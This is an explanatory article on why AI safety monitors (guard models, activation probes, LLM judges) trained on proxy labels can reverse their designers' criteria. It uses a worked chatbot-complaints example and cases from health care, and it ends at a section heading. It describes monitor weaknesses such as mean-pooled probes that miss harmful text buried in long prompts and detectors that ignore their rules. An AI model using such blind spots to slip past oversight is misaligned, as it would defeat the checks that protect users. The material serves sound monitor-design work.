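# When Safety Monitors Trained on Labels Contradict Their Designers' Criteria

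## Safety monitors, labels and stated criteria

A safety monitor is a model or rule that scores the inputs, outputs or actions of an AI system and decides which to flag, block or send for review. Developers run monitors on chatbots, image generators and software agents, usually separately from the system itself. Most monitors are trained on labels, which are recorded answers, such as "unsafe", attached to past cases. The people in charge of a monitor also tend to write down what it must catch and which cases matter most. Ordinary training does not ensure that the labels agree with these written criteria.

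Suppose a company runs a companion chatbot, and its safety team writes that conversations with vulnerable users should be reviewed first. Using two years of complaints, the team labels each old conversation 1 if staff upheld a complaint about it and 0 if not, then trains a monitor to predict the label. Someone later finds that the monitor gives "user discloses a vulnerability" a negative weight, so mentioning self-harm moves a conversation down the review queue. The monitor predicts upheld complaints well, as it was trained to, but vulnerable users in these records seldom had one, perhaps because people in a crisis do not fill in complaint forms.

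The team's written requirement is a *stated criterion*. The sentence "vulnerable users come first" leaves out details the team needs to decide whether the minus sign contradicts the criterion and what to do next.

### Kinds of monitor

A *guard model* is a language model that developers have trained to classify prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. Much of its appeal is that developers can update or recalibrate it without changing the assistant it monitors. Llama Guard, from 2023, takes a list of hazard categories along with the text and returns a verdict and any categories violated. Most later guards follow that design, according to *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026), and current ones have between 1 and 9 billion parameters, so they need a graphics processor to answer quickly. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes an open-weight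 guard that checks only incoming prompts. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) announced a *policy-conditioned guard*, which takes the developer's full written policy as input along with the content to classify.

An *activation probe* is far smaller. While a language model processes text, it computes long lists of internal numbers, called activations. A probe is a small classifier that takes those numbers as input, so it needs almost no extra computation. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their best probes performed about as well as a classifier based on Gemini 2.5 Flash, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. The paper's findings shaped the probes that Google DeepMind now runs in the public versions of Gemini.

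That more expensive classifier was a *prompted language-model judge*, a general-purpose model that is given a transcript and asked whether it breaks the rules, with no special training for the task. When Kramár and colleagues used the probe for clear cases and the judge for doubtful ones (about 8%), the combination made fewer errors than either did alone, though the error bars were wide. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared 22 judges on 3,010 samples, half of which contained misbehaviour. The share of misbehaviour they missed ranged from under 10% to about 70%, depending on the judge.

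A *hand-built rule* is a decision rule whose signals, directions and weights people set and can read. It can be as simple as "block any plan that exceeds the budget", and it can be used alongside a trained score. *NEXUS* (2026) describes a system for AI agents that use software tools, which combines explicit rules, an inspection of the arguments that the agent passes to each tool, and a learned risk score with cut-offs. The learned score alone could not distinguish budget abuse from plans that only needed confirmation or revision. When the developers varied the cut-offs in the full system, it still caught 94.2% of unsafe plans each time, because the rules and inspections caught those plans regardless of the learned score.

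### Labels, weights and thresholds

The *intended target* is what the team wants to detect, whether or not anybody recorded it. A *label* is the recorded answer that the monitor is trained to reproduce. For the companion chatbot, the target is harm to a user and the label is an upheld complaint. An upheld complaint is a *proxy label* because it stands in for the target and can differ from it systematically.

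Safety monitors usually learn their designers' criteria only through labels. OpenAI explains that developers build a traditional safety classifier by curating thousands of safe and unsafe examples under a written policy, then training the classifier on those examples. If the examples fail to show something the policy requires, the classifier doesn't learn it. Some developers generate the examples directly from the written criteria. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic trained detectors for bioweapons requests on about 70,000 prompts, all of which Claude models had generated from a written constitution that sets out permitted and restricted content. Even these detectors learned from labeled prompts rather than from the constitution itself. A prompted judge skips this training, but it still depends on labels if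 someone uses them to choose its prompt or count its errors.

What training produces, in the simplest case, is a set of weights. The standard form is the logistic score:

$$\text{score} = \sigma\left(b + w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_kx_k\right), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Each *x* is a signal, 1 if present and 0 if absent, and each *w* is the weight on that signal. The intercept *b* sets the score when no signal is present, and σ maps the sum to a score between 0 and 1. For example, the companion chatbot's monitor might have an intercept of −3 and weights of 2 on "reply names a drug dose", 1.5 on "reply urges secrecy" and −0.9 on "user discloses a vulnerability". A conversation with the first two signals has a sum of 0.5 and a score of 0.62. If the user also discloses a vulnerability, the sum falls to −0.4 and the score to 0.40. If the team flags every conversation that scores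 above 0.5, the disclosure removes this one from the reviewers' list.

*J-Miner* (2026) reduces fine-tuned language-model classifiers to readable scorecards, here of 16 signals each. The spam scorecard has a negative intercept, so a message is classed as not spam by default, and words such as "click" and "cash" raise the score. In the toxicity scorecard, "hate" raises the score, but so does "absolutely", a word that a moderation policy is unlikely to mention. Across six tasks, 95 of the 96 weights were positive where the signal was more common in the positive class and negative where it was less common, so the sign of a fitted weight mostly reflects how the signal was distributed between classes in the data.

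Activation probes use the same kind of formula, but their signals are unnamed activation coordinates. A guard model has billions of weights, none of which corresponds to "vulnerability". In both cases, the team can't look for a minus sign next to "vulnerability", so it has to change the input and see how the score changes.

The *threshold* is the score above which the monitor acts. The miss rate is the share of harmful cases that the monitor lets through, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms. Because far more traffic is harmless than harmful, even a low false alarm rate can create a lot of work for reviewers. At a rate of 1%, they would have to read 10,000 of every million harmless conversations. Kramár and colleagues chose their thresholds by minimising a weighted mix of the two errors, with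 the heaviest weight on false alarms over traffic unrelated to cyberattacks. Choosing those weights means deciding which errors matter most, even if that decision never appears in a safety policy.

*AUROC* measures a monitor's performance without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that the monitor scores a randomly chosen harmful case higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. It is a poor guide to performance at the very low false alarm rates a busy product needs, so Cunningham and colleagues replaced it with a version that covers only false alarm rates between 0.1% and 10%, on a logarithmic scale. A bigger problem is that "harmful" here means "labelled harmful". The monitor with −0.9 on vulnerability can have an excellent AUROC when measured on complaint labels, and correcting the sign by hand will probably lower it.

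### Five forms of stated criterion

The requirement "Vulnerable users come first" could mean several things, and a team cannot check a monitor against it until they choose one meaning. Most such requirements fit one of five forms, and each form suggests a different test.

| Form | Example of a criterion | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Direction: a signal may only raise risk | A disclosure of self-harm never lowers the score | Add the disclosure to 500 conversations, change nothing else, and look for any score that falls |
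| Sufficiency: one violation is enough | One usable set of weapon instructions makes a whole transcript unsafe | Insert the instructions into long harmless transcripts; the monitor must flag every one |
| Priority: one harm outranks another | Child-safety cases go ahead of all fraud cases | Compare the mildest child-safety case on file with the worst fraud case |
| Irrelevance: a feature must not matter | The user's dialect has no effect | Rewrite the same message in another dialect; the score must stay where it was, within a stated tolerance |
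| Dependence on the written rule | The verdict follows the policy in force | Keep the post and swap a policy that bans it for one that allows it; the verdict must flip |

Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, built direction and sufficiency into small, readable models that imitated individual raters of AI output. The signals were 483 concepts that a text may contain, such as ammunition. One model was a logistic regression with no negative weights, so a concept could push a text towards "unsafe" or have no effect. The other was a list of rules, each a combination of concepts, and a text counted as unsafe if it met any one of them. The researchers reasoned that people call a text unsafe because of something in it, and that nobody calls a text safe because it mentions food. For the same reason, they left out signals for the absence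 of a concept, which kept the models from learning one kind of irrelevant pattern, such as that a text is unsafe if it doesn't mention food.

The one-sided picture, in which signals can only raise the score, suits raters of offensive or dangerous text but may not suit every monitor. For example, a reply to a suicidal user is arguably safer if it includes the number of a crisis line, so a team may want that signal to lower the score. It is therefore best to specify for each signal which way it should move the score.

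A policy that one violation is enough is easy to contradict by accident. The simplest probes do this by scoring every token (a word or piece of a word) and taking the mean, so a dangerous paragraph in a very long prompt barely changes the result. In the bioweapons tests of Cunningham and colleagues, the probe that averaged over the whole prompt did worse than the smallest stand-alone classifier they tried. A variant that kept a running average and used its highest value did much better. Kramár and colleagues changed their design for the same reason, taking the highest-scoring tokens where earlier probes had taken a weighted average. Neither team presents this as a question of written policy.

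A monitor can depend on the written rule only if it receives the rule. OpenAI's policy-conditioned guard does, so a gaming forum can use it to ban posts about cheating while another site allows them. But a monitor can receive a rule without applying it. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026), some detectors scored just as well with the rule deleted, a failure known as rule blindness.

### What a weighted sum can express

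Direction depends only on the sign of a weight. If the weight on a self-harm disclosure is zero or more, switching on that signal alone cannot lower the sum, whatever the other weights are, and because σ preserves order, it cannot lower the score either. Anyone can check the sign by reading the column of weights. But a single sentence from a user may switch on two signals, and if the other has a negative weight, the score can still fall. The test in the table therefore edits the conversation and recomputes the signals from it.

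A weighted sum can also express sufficiency if the weights are chosen carefully. In the worked example, the intercept is −3 and the monitor flags sums above 0, so a signal that should be enough by itself needs a weight over 3, and there must be no negative weights that could cancel it. Neither the dose nor the secrecy signal meets both conditions.

The priority criterion is harder to satisfy because it depends on the sizes of all the weights together. Changing the weight on vulnerability from −0.9 to +0.9 satisfies the direction criterion. But a conversation whose only signal is a vulnerable user then has a sum of −2.1, while one with a dose and secrecy but no vulnerable user still has 0.5 and goes first. The weight on vulnerability would have to exceed 3.5, the sum of the other two weights, to put every vulnerable user ahead. If a team ranks all its signals, the same requirement applies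 at every rank. Şimşek's *Linear Decision Rule as Aspiration for Simple Decision Heuristics* gives the condition for yes-or-no signals: each weight must be larger than the sum of all the weights after it, as in 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125. If the team halves the weight at each rank for 20 signals, the largest weight is 524,288 times the smallest.

Nothing in training favors such weights. Şimşek fitted linear models to 51 datasets from fields such as medicine, business and sport, after reducing every attribute to yes or no. On average, 17% of the models had weights that met the condition, and in 32 of the datasets fewer than 1% did. Yet the models mostly behaved as if their weights met it. In the median dataset, using only the heaviest signal on which the two cases differed gave the same result as using the whole sum in 96% of comparisons.

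That offers a safety team only limited reassurance. The ranking in those comparisons came from the models' own weights, and a ranking that people wrote down in advance could easily do worse. The exceptions are also the cases in which several less important signals oppose one important signal. A priority criterion exists for exactly these cases, but a random test sample will contain few of them.

If every signal is a whole number with a known ceiling, weights can still enforce a strict order, as decimal digits do. When no count exceeds 9, for example, weights of 100, 10 and 1 make one unit of the first signal outweigh the largest possible total from the other two. Razzaq, Theurkauf and colleagues (2026) state this for robots that plan routes under ranked objectives in *Multi-Objective Kinodynamic Motion Planning with Asymptotic Pareto Optimality*. They then prove that no single score, whether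 a weighted sum or any other function, can enforce a strict order on continuous quantities. Each value of the first quantity would need its own interval of scores to preserve the ranking on the second. These intervals could not overlap, and the number line cannot hold as many separate intervals as a continuous quantity has values.

Classifier probabilities are effectively continuous. A team that combines two classifier scores and wants to put child safety first therefore has to round the child-safety score to a few levels, or compare the two scores in order without ever adding them. The team could also treat nearly equal scores as ties, but Razzaq and colleagues show that with three or more objectives this can discard the best candidate and leave the last objective arbitrarily bad.

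Whether strict priority is worth this trouble depends on the criterion. Baum, Binkytė and colleagues (2026) argue for it in *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught*. They discuss training AI agents by reward, but their argument applies to any weighted sum. Once violating a norm is just a penalty in the sum, a large enough gain can outweigh it, as when a driver in a hurry decides that speeding is worth the fine. Societies mostly accept this for speed limits, but Baum and colleagues argue that for fraud or a breach of confidence, the violator's gain should not count at all. In a monitor, a finite weight on a user's vulnerability likewise determines how many other signals are needed to outweigh it.

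In a footnote, they also give the main reason to hesitate about a strict order, which is that it fixes which consideration takes priority in every context, including ones nobody thought of. For example, a queue that gave absolute priority to disclosed vulnerability would put an anxious student's homework question ahead of a credible bomb threat. A team that writes "comes first" may well mean "counts for a lot", which a large positive weight can express.

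### Values and beliefs

Whether the minus sign on vulnerability is an error depends on what kind of statement the criterion is. "Conversations with vulnerable users come first" expresses a value, something the team wants to happen, whereas "Vulnerable users are more likely to come to harm" expresses a belief about the world. Philosophers call this a difference in *direction of fit*. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes*, a belief is false if it does not fit the world, while a desire is unsatisfied, not false, if the world does not fit it.

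The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe illustrated this with an example that Sobel and Copp (2001) retell in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*. A man goes shopping with a list while a detective writes down what he buys. If the purchases differ from the list, the man has made a mistake, but if they differ from the detective's notes, the notes are wrong. Sobel and Copp reject direction of fit as a theory of what beliefs and desires are. A safety team doesn't need to settle that dispute, because it only has to sort its own sentences, and it can usefully ask whether each one is like the shopping list or the detective's notes.

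If the criterion states what the team wants, no number of complaints can refute it, and the monitor has to change when a trained weight contradicts it. Evidence may still lead the team to want something else, for example if it discovers that its queue leaves violent threats unread for two days, but this wouldn't show that the old value was false. If the criterion is instead a factual claim, the team has to be prepared to find that it is wrong. Good evidence that users who disclose a vulnerability come to harm less often than others would mean that the negative weight was right and the criterion wrong.

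The evidence must concern the same thing as the belief. Complaint records can refute the belief that vulnerable users bring more upheld complaints. Using them to refute the belief that vulnerable users come to more harm would require upheld complaints to track harm equally well for vulnerable users and for everyone else, which is the point in doubt.

Many criteria can be read as either forecasts or commitments. "A mention of self-harm may only raise the score" might be a forecast that such conversations go wrong more often, or a commitment never to count such a mention in the chatbot's favour, whatever the statistics show. Criteria that call a feature irrelevant are usually commitments. For example, a team may bar the monitor from using dialect even though dialect may well predict the label. To tell the two apart, teams can write next to each criterion what finding would make them withdraw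 it, and treat the criterion as a value if no finding would.

According to *Making Better use of Scientific Knowledge*, a *Psychological Science* article about evidence in social policy, people who fail to separate fact from value waste what they know and argue needlessly. This can easily happen in a review meeting about a monitor. The data scientist defends the negative weight by citing its accuracy on new complaints, and the policy lead answers that vulnerable users come first. They can both be right, because the data scientist is talking about the complaints and the policy lead is talking about what the company owes its users.

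## How training on labels can reverse a safety criterion

The companion chatbot's monitor can end up with a negative weight on vulnerability even if the code has no bugs and the data scientist makes no mistakes. This happens if complaints record far less of the harm to vulnerable users than of the harm to everyone else. A small invented dataset shows each step.

### The complaints example in numbers

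Suppose the company has 10,000 old conversations, 2,000 of them with vulnerable users. Harm resulted from 30% of those 2,000 conversations and 10% of the other 8,000. Staff upheld complaints only where harm had occurred, so every label of 1 is correct. But only 20% of the harms to vulnerable users led to an upheld complaint, compared with 80% of the harms to other users.

| | Vulnerable users | Other users |
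|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| Ended in harm | 600 (30%) | 800 (10%) |
| Share of harms with an upheld complaint | 20% | 80% |
| Labelled 1 | 120 (6%) | 640 (8%) |

The training data contain the last row and nothing about the two rows above it. If vulnerability is the monitor's only signal, its logistic weight is the difference between the two groups' log odds, where the odds are the probability of a label divided by the probability of no label:

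$$w = \ln\frac{0.06}{0.94} - \ln\frac{0.08}{0.92} \approx -0.31$$

With actual harm as the label, the same calculation gives

$$w = \ln\frac{0.30}{0.70} - \ln\frac{0.10}{0.90} \approx +1.35$$

Suppose reviewers have time for 2,000 conversations. The fitted monitor scores vulnerable users at 0.06 and everyone else at 0.08, so the reviewers read only conversations with the other users. The table compares the average results of this queue with those of two alternatives.

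| Who gets the 2,000 reviews | Labelled cases found | Real harms found |
|---|---|---|
| Highest scores from the fitted monitor | 160 | 200 |
| A random selection | 152 | 280 |
| Vulnerable users first | 120 | 600 |

A test on the labels ranks the three queues in exactly the wrong order. AUROC calculated on the labels also reverses the ranking. The fitted monitor scores 0.52 on complaint labels and the vulnerable-first rule scores 0.48, but on actual harm they would score 0.37 and 0.63. The team can calculate only the complaint-label scores, because nobody recorded the actual harms.

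Testing on conversations kept out of training doesn't help, because their labels come from the same complaints process. In *Ground(less) Truth*, Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) point out that, for prediction models in general, strong results on held-out proxy labels do not show that the predictions are valid for the real target. They recommend the Oracle Test, a thought experiment in which you imagine a model that predicts the proxy perfectly and consider what worries would remain. Here, a perfect predictor of upheld complaints would still miss 480 of the 600 harms to vulnerable users.

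More data of the same kind makes the team more confident in the wrong answer. With 10,000 conversations, the 95% confidence interval for the weight runs from about −0.51 to −0.11, so the negative weight is already statistically significant. With a million conversations and the same rates, the interval narrows to between −0.33 and −0.29.

### When the sign flips

Let *h* be the share of conversations that end in harm and *r* the share of harms that complaints record, with subscripts *v* for vulnerable users and *o* for others. The label rates are then $r_v h_v$ and $r_o h_o$. Because log odds rise with probability, the weight is negative exactly when the first rate is lower than the second, which rearranges to

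$$\frac{r_v}{r_o} < \frac{h_o}{h_v}$$

In the example, the left side is 0.20/0.80 = 0.25 and the right side is 0.10/0.30 = 0.33, so the sign flips. The more common harm is among vulnerable users relative to others, the larger the gap in recording rates must be to flip the sign. When harm is three times as common among vulnerable users, the sign flips if complaints record their harms at less than a third of the rate for others.

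A low recording rate does not flip the weight's sign if the rate is the same for both groups. If complaints recorded 20% of harms in each group, the label rates would be 6% and 2% and the weight would be +1.14. When the inequality narrowly fails, the weight has the right sign but can be much too small. For example, if complaints recorded 40% of harms to vulnerable users and 80% of harms to others, the weight would be +0.45, a third of the correct size. That monitor would satisfy a direction criterion but could easily violate a priority criterion.

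If staff also uphold some complaints where no harm occurred, the label rates being compared have to include those complaints. If the monitor has other signals, the comparison has to be between conversations that are alike in those signals.

Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, prove a more general result. Suppose a feature is positively correlated with the true outcome and negatively correlated with the proxy, or the reverse, among cases alike in all other features. Then leaving the feature out of a model trained on the proxy reduces the squared error on the true outcome, even though it usually worsens the fit to the proxy. The simplest version of the result requires the model to be linear in that feature, which is always true of a yes-or-no signal. For example, the random queue in the table above ignores vulnerability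 and finds 80 more real harms than the fitted monitor, but 8 fewer labelled cases.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues' main example is the prediction of crime from arrest records. If two people have the same number of past arrests, the one who lives in a more heavily policed neighbourhood probably committed fewer offences, because each offence there is more likely to lead to an arrest. Among people with the same record, living in that neighbourhood therefore predicts more future arrests but less future crime, provided the neighbourhood itself has little effect on behaviour. The health-care algorithm that predicted patients' costs instead of their needs had a similar problem. The researchers also show that extra features generally help if the proxy differs from the truth only by random noise unrelated to the features. Careless labelling therefore threatens a safety criterion less than labelling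 that is consistently worse for one kind of user.

Leaving out a signal works only when the monitor has a separate input for it. In *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, Islev, Gaebler and Goel (2026) took 1,112 applications to a master's programme and raised men's admission scores and lowered women's by up to 2.5 points on average, on a scale from 4 to 20. They then trained models on text embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a document) and left gender out of the inputs. The embeddings still revealed gender almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.996. When the scores were distorted most, the share of women among the top-ranked fifth of applicants fell to almost zero. A guard model or activation probe also works from rich representations of text, so deleting a "vulnerability" field from its training data probably won't stop it from learning who complains.

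### Outcomes changed by treatment

In the complaints example, the labels are wrong about what happened, but a sign can also flip when every label is right, if someone has already acted on the signal. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the classic case, a mid-1990s project that tested machine learning on patients with pneumonia. The project aimed to predict each patient's probability of death, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk ones at home.

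One of the systems in the project learned readable rules, and on one dataset it learned that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, which was so effective that they died less often than other patients. But the rule was dangerous as a guide to who could safely stay at home, because asthmatics who went without that care were at much higher risk.

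Neural networks were the most accurate models in the project, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression. The team assumed that the networks had learned the asthma pattern too, and knew of ways to remove it, such as retraining without asthmatic patients. But the team worried about patterns it didn't know about. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received aggressive treatment, and a network might have learned to recommend sending them home. The team therefore chose logistic regression. That model had also learned that asthma lowered risk, but anyone could see the weight and change it to zero or a positive number.

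About twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues trained a newer kind of readable model on 14,199 of the project's patients and found the asthma effect again. They also found that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain seemed to lower the risk of death, which the original study had not noticed. They suspected the same cause, earlier or more aggressive care, but had not confirmed it. The later model is also evidence that readable models need not be less accurate. Its AUROC on these patients was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a random forest, a method that combines many decision trees.

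The same reversal can happen with a chatbot. Suppose the company already passes every disclosure of self-harm to a human counsellor, who prevents four harms out of five. Harm among vulnerable users falls from 30% to 6%, while it stays at 10% for everyone else. Even if the company records every harm perfectly, the monitor's weight on vulnerability is now −0.55. If the company then uses the monitor's score to decide who gets a counsellor, it takes counsellors away from the people they were protecting. To make that decision well, the company must estimate the harm that would occur *without* a counsellor, but its labels recorded harm *with* one. Guerdan and colleagues call this problem *intervention effects*.

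In this example, the team would notice the mistake after launch if it still recorded every harm, because the monitor's accuracy would collapse when harm among vulnerable users went back to 30%. But accuracy can also rise while a model does harm, as van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) show in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*. In their hypothetical example, a cancer centre uses a survival model to limit radiotherapy to the patients with the longest predicted survival, who have slow-growing tumours. Fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre now withholds treatment from the patients who would benefit most. They die sooner, as the model predicted, and its measured accuracy improves.

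How to interpret a change in accuracy depends on who was already getting help. If a new monitor's flags lead to protective action where there was none before, a fall in its accuracy can be a sign of success, because the action prevents the harms it predicted. A team that then retrains on records from this period without noting which conversations were flagged can recreate the asthma rule, because the prevented harms make risky conversations look safe.

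### Sparse data

A weight can also have the wrong sign by chance. Suppose a team has perfect harm labels but only five of its conversations involve vulnerable users. If 30% of such conversations end in harm, the probability that none of the five did is 0.7⁵, or 17%. If none did, the fitted weight is negative, and training will keep lowering it unless something limits its size.

Peduzzi, Concato and colleagues (1996), in *A Simulation Study of the Number of Events per Variable*, measured how far fitted weights fall from their true values. They used data on 673 heart patients, 252 of whom had died, and a logistic model with seven signals. From this model they simulated 500 samples at each of several death counts and refitted the weights to each sample. The true weight for a history of heart failure, which 7% of the patients had, was 0.51. With 14 deaths in the sample, or two per signal, the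 estimates ranged from −0.85 to 2.75. Even with 175 deaths, or 25 per signal, the lowest estimate was still negative, at −0.67.

Few of these reversals were statistically significant. With two deaths per signal, no signal had a weight significantly in the wrong direction in more than 3% of samples. A significance test will therefore catch most reversals caused by sparse data, and more data will correct them. The reversal in the complaints example will go undetected by such a test and persist with more data.

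Peduzzi and colleagues found no major problems with ten or more events per signal, and ten became a common rule of thumb. *Bias in Odds Ratios From Logistic Regression Methods With Sparse Data Sets* calls this rule too simple because the signal's rarity also matters. Its simulations suggest caution when there are fewer than 10 events and the signal is present in under 10% of cases, even if the model has only that one signal. Small samples also tend to exaggerate associations, according to *No rationale for 1 variable per 10 events criterion*. Safety monitors are likely to face these conditions often, since the most important signals, such as a credible threat to a named person, may appear in very few labelled conversations.

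More flexible models have the same problem where data is sparse. In the pneumonia model of Caruana and colleagues, the predicted risk of death fell after age 100. They attributed this to mild overfitting, because the dataset had very few patients over 95.

### Frequent harms and severe harms

Standard classifier training adds up the errors over all examples and counts every "unsafe" label equally. The trained score therefore estimates how often a kind of conversation is unsafe, not how harmful the unsafe ones are. Suppose 2% of conversations that mention a weapon are unsafe, compared with 5% of all others, where most of the unsafe content is insults. With accurate labels, "mentions a weapon" gets a weight of −0.95, which lowers the score. If the team considers a weapons case 50 times as bad as an insult, the average harm per conversation is 20 times higher where a weapon is mentioned, but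 the labels don't record this difference in severity.

In *BingoGuard*, Yin, Laban and colleagues (2025) tested whether guard models follow severity anyway. They defined four severity levels for each of 11 harmful topics, and people checked the level of each of 988 test responses. All the guards detected severe responses much better than mild ones. LlamaGuard3, for instance, caught 10% of level 1 responses and 77% of level 3 responses. But from level 3 to level 4, the most severe, its detection rate slipped to 75%, and the older LlamaGuard2's fell from 73% to 66%.

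The guards' probability of "unsafe" tracked severity even less closely. For LlamaGuard3 and a guard called MD-Judge, the average probability did not rise steadily with the severity level, and LlamaGuard3's average was above 0.9 at every level. A team that sorts its review queue by this number would get a nearly arbitrary order among the flagged cases. Yin and colleagues suspect the cause is the training objective, which fits only "safe" or "unsafe". They also suggest that one guard's training data may have contained mostly severe examples, but they ran no experiment to separate the two explanations.

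The paper's own guard learned to predict severity level as a separate output, and did so far better than GPT-4o with five examples in its prompt. But its probability of "unsafe" was still unreliable for ranking responses. It put them in the wrong order for 80 of the 279 queries with several responses, compared with 56 for LlamaGuard3. A team that wants to see severe cases first should therefore train on severity and sort by the severity output.

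### Correlated signals

A negative weight does not always contradict the designers' criterion. When two signals overlap, the weight on one may only correct the other. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Blood pressure normally rises with age, so a good model subtracts the part that age explains. Age then gets a weight even though it carries no information about the disease by itself. Statisticians call such a signal a *suppressor variable*.

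Suppose the chatbot's monitor gives each distress word in a conversation a weight of 0.5 and gives "user discloses a vulnerability" a weight of −1.5. A typical disclosure contains three distress words, so the two effects cancel and adding the disclosure leaves the score unchanged. In that case, the negative weight only stops those words from counting as evidence of a harmful reply. But when a user discloses a vulnerability without using any distress words, the score falls by 1.5, which violates the criterion "a disclosure never lowers the score". The edit test for a direction criterion therefore has to include both kinds of conversation.

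Whether a signal's weight is positive or negative can depend on which other signals are in the model. *Simpson's Paradox, Lord's Paradox, and Suppression Effects are the same phenomenon* (Tu, Gunnell and Gilthorpe, 2008) describes cases in which an association shrinks, grows or reverses once the analysis controls for another variable. Caruana and colleagues also warn that, in their readable models, adding or removing a feature would change the graphs of the remaining features. A team that adds a signal to its monitor therefore has to recheck the existing ones.

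Explanation software does not solve the problem for larger models. Haufe and colleagues show that popular methods for assigning importance to each input, including LIME and SHAP, can also give importance to suppressors. So a report that a guard model "relies on" vulnerability may describe the same kind of harmless correction.

Correlated signals can also cause a real contradiction. When Islev and colleagues trained their model on the original admission scores, with no bias added, changing an application's names, pronouns and other cues from female to male lowered its predicted score by 0.67 points on average. They suggest that the embeddings missed some relevant qualities that were more common among women, so the model used gender as a substitute. The effect nearly disappeared when they gave a model richer information about the applicants. A similar effect in a monitor would violate a criterion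 that treats the feature as irrelevant, even if the labels were correct, and the remedy would be to give the monitor better signals.

### A monitor that takes its weights from labelled dialogues

Several of these causes can act on a single monitor. *Do You Feel Comfortable?* (Park, Afroogh and colleagues, 2025) presents GAUGE, a monitor built to detect chatbot replies that gradually deepen a young user's distress without openly toxic language. As a language model writes a reply, it assigns a probability to every word that could come next. For each word on a fixed list of emotion words, GAUGE averages the logarithm of this probability over the reply, producing a list of numbers, **z**, with one entry per emotion word. The words need not appear in the reply, so GAUGE can detect a drift towards despair before the chatbot writes anything despairing.

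The risk weights, λ, come from DiaSafety, a dataset of dialogues labelled safe or unsafe. All the weights start at zero. For each chatbot turn, GAUGE scales **z** to length 1, which gives **ẑ**, and applies the update

$$\lambda \leftarrow (1-\beta)\,\lambda + \alpha\, S\, \hat{\mathbf{z}}$$

where *S* is +1 if the dialogue is labelled unsafe and −1 if it is labelled safe, α sets the size of the step, and β makes older dialogues fade. Written out in full, the result is a running total of the unsafe lists minus the safe ones, with recent dialogues counting most. In use, GAUGE scores a new reply by the cosine similarity between λ and **z**, which measures how closely the two lists point in the same direction.

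With balanced labels, this rule can learn which emotion words are more probable in unsafe dialogues than in safe ones. It cannot learn how serious a case is, because *S* has only two values. It also treats every turn in an unsafe dialogue as unsafe, even the harmless ones. Nothing links the sign of a word's weight to the word's meaning. If raters mostly marked sympathetic replies to desperate users as safe, and "hopeless" was more probable in those replies, the rule would lower the weight on "hopeless".

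The rule differs from logistic regression in two relevant ways. Logistic regression makes smaller changes as its predictions improve, which lets it correct one signal for its overlap with another. GAUGE takes the same size of step however well it already scores the dialogue, so near-synonyms all count in full. GAUGE also lacks the intercept that logistic regression uses to absorb the overall share of unsafe examples. Because logarithms of probabilities are negative, an imbalance in the labels can then flip signs. Suppose the log probability of "hopeless" averages −10 in unsafe turns and −12 in safe ones, so the word is more probable in unsafe turns. Ignoring the fading and the scaling, 50 turns of each kind give a total of −500 + 600 = +100. With 60 unsafe turns and 40 safe ones, the total is −600 + 480 = −120, which gives the word a negative weight.

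On the DiaSafety test set, GAUGE had an AUROC of 0.67, compared with 0.59 for Llama-Guard-3. This is a real improvement on a hard task, but 0.67 is still far from reliable, and the test labels come from the same dataset as the training labels. On 299 prompts about risks to children, GAUGE missed 6% and Llama-Guard-3 missed 97%. Those rates don't include false alarms, so a monitor that flagged everything would have scored 0%. Park and colleagues acknowledge that a supportive reply such as "I understand why you feel hopeless" may get a high risk score, and that the fixed word list misses slang and emojis.

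Each weight in λ belongs to a named word, so a team could read the list and correct it by hand, as the pneumonia team could with asthma. But correcting the signs would not be enough for this monitor, because a word with a positive weight can become more likely and still lower the risk score. With only two words, weighted 0.8 and 0.6, a reply whose **z** is (−10, −12) has a cosine similarity of −0.973. If the second word becomes more probable, so that **z** is (−10, −10), the similarity falls to −0.990. This happens because cosine similarity depends on the proportions between the entries of **z**, not on their overall size.

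## Evidence from health care: predicting cost instead of need

The best-known real case of a badly chosen label is an American health-care algorithm that predicted how much patients' care would cost. Hospitals used its scores to decide who needed extra care. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues had the algorithm's inputs, its scores, the label it predicted and the patients' medical records, so they could compare patients' costs with their need for care. Outside researchers rarely get all four, because companies usually keep such algorithms secret.

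### What the algorithm predicted

The algorithm ranked patients for "high-risk care management", programmes that give people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointment slots. Places are scarce because the programmes are expensive. By industry estimates, health systems apply algorithms like this one to about 200 million people in the United States each year.

The algorithm used a year of each patient's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs, to predict their total medical spending in the following year. It did not use race. The hospital that Obermeyer and colleagues studied automatically put patients forward for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile. It asked primary care doctors to consider enrolling patients who scored above the 55th.

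Cost was a reasonable label to try. The programme exists partly to save money, sick people tend to cost more, and insurance claims already record every patient's costs. When the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used algorithms, it also measured their accuracy by how well they predicted cost.

### Illness at equal scores

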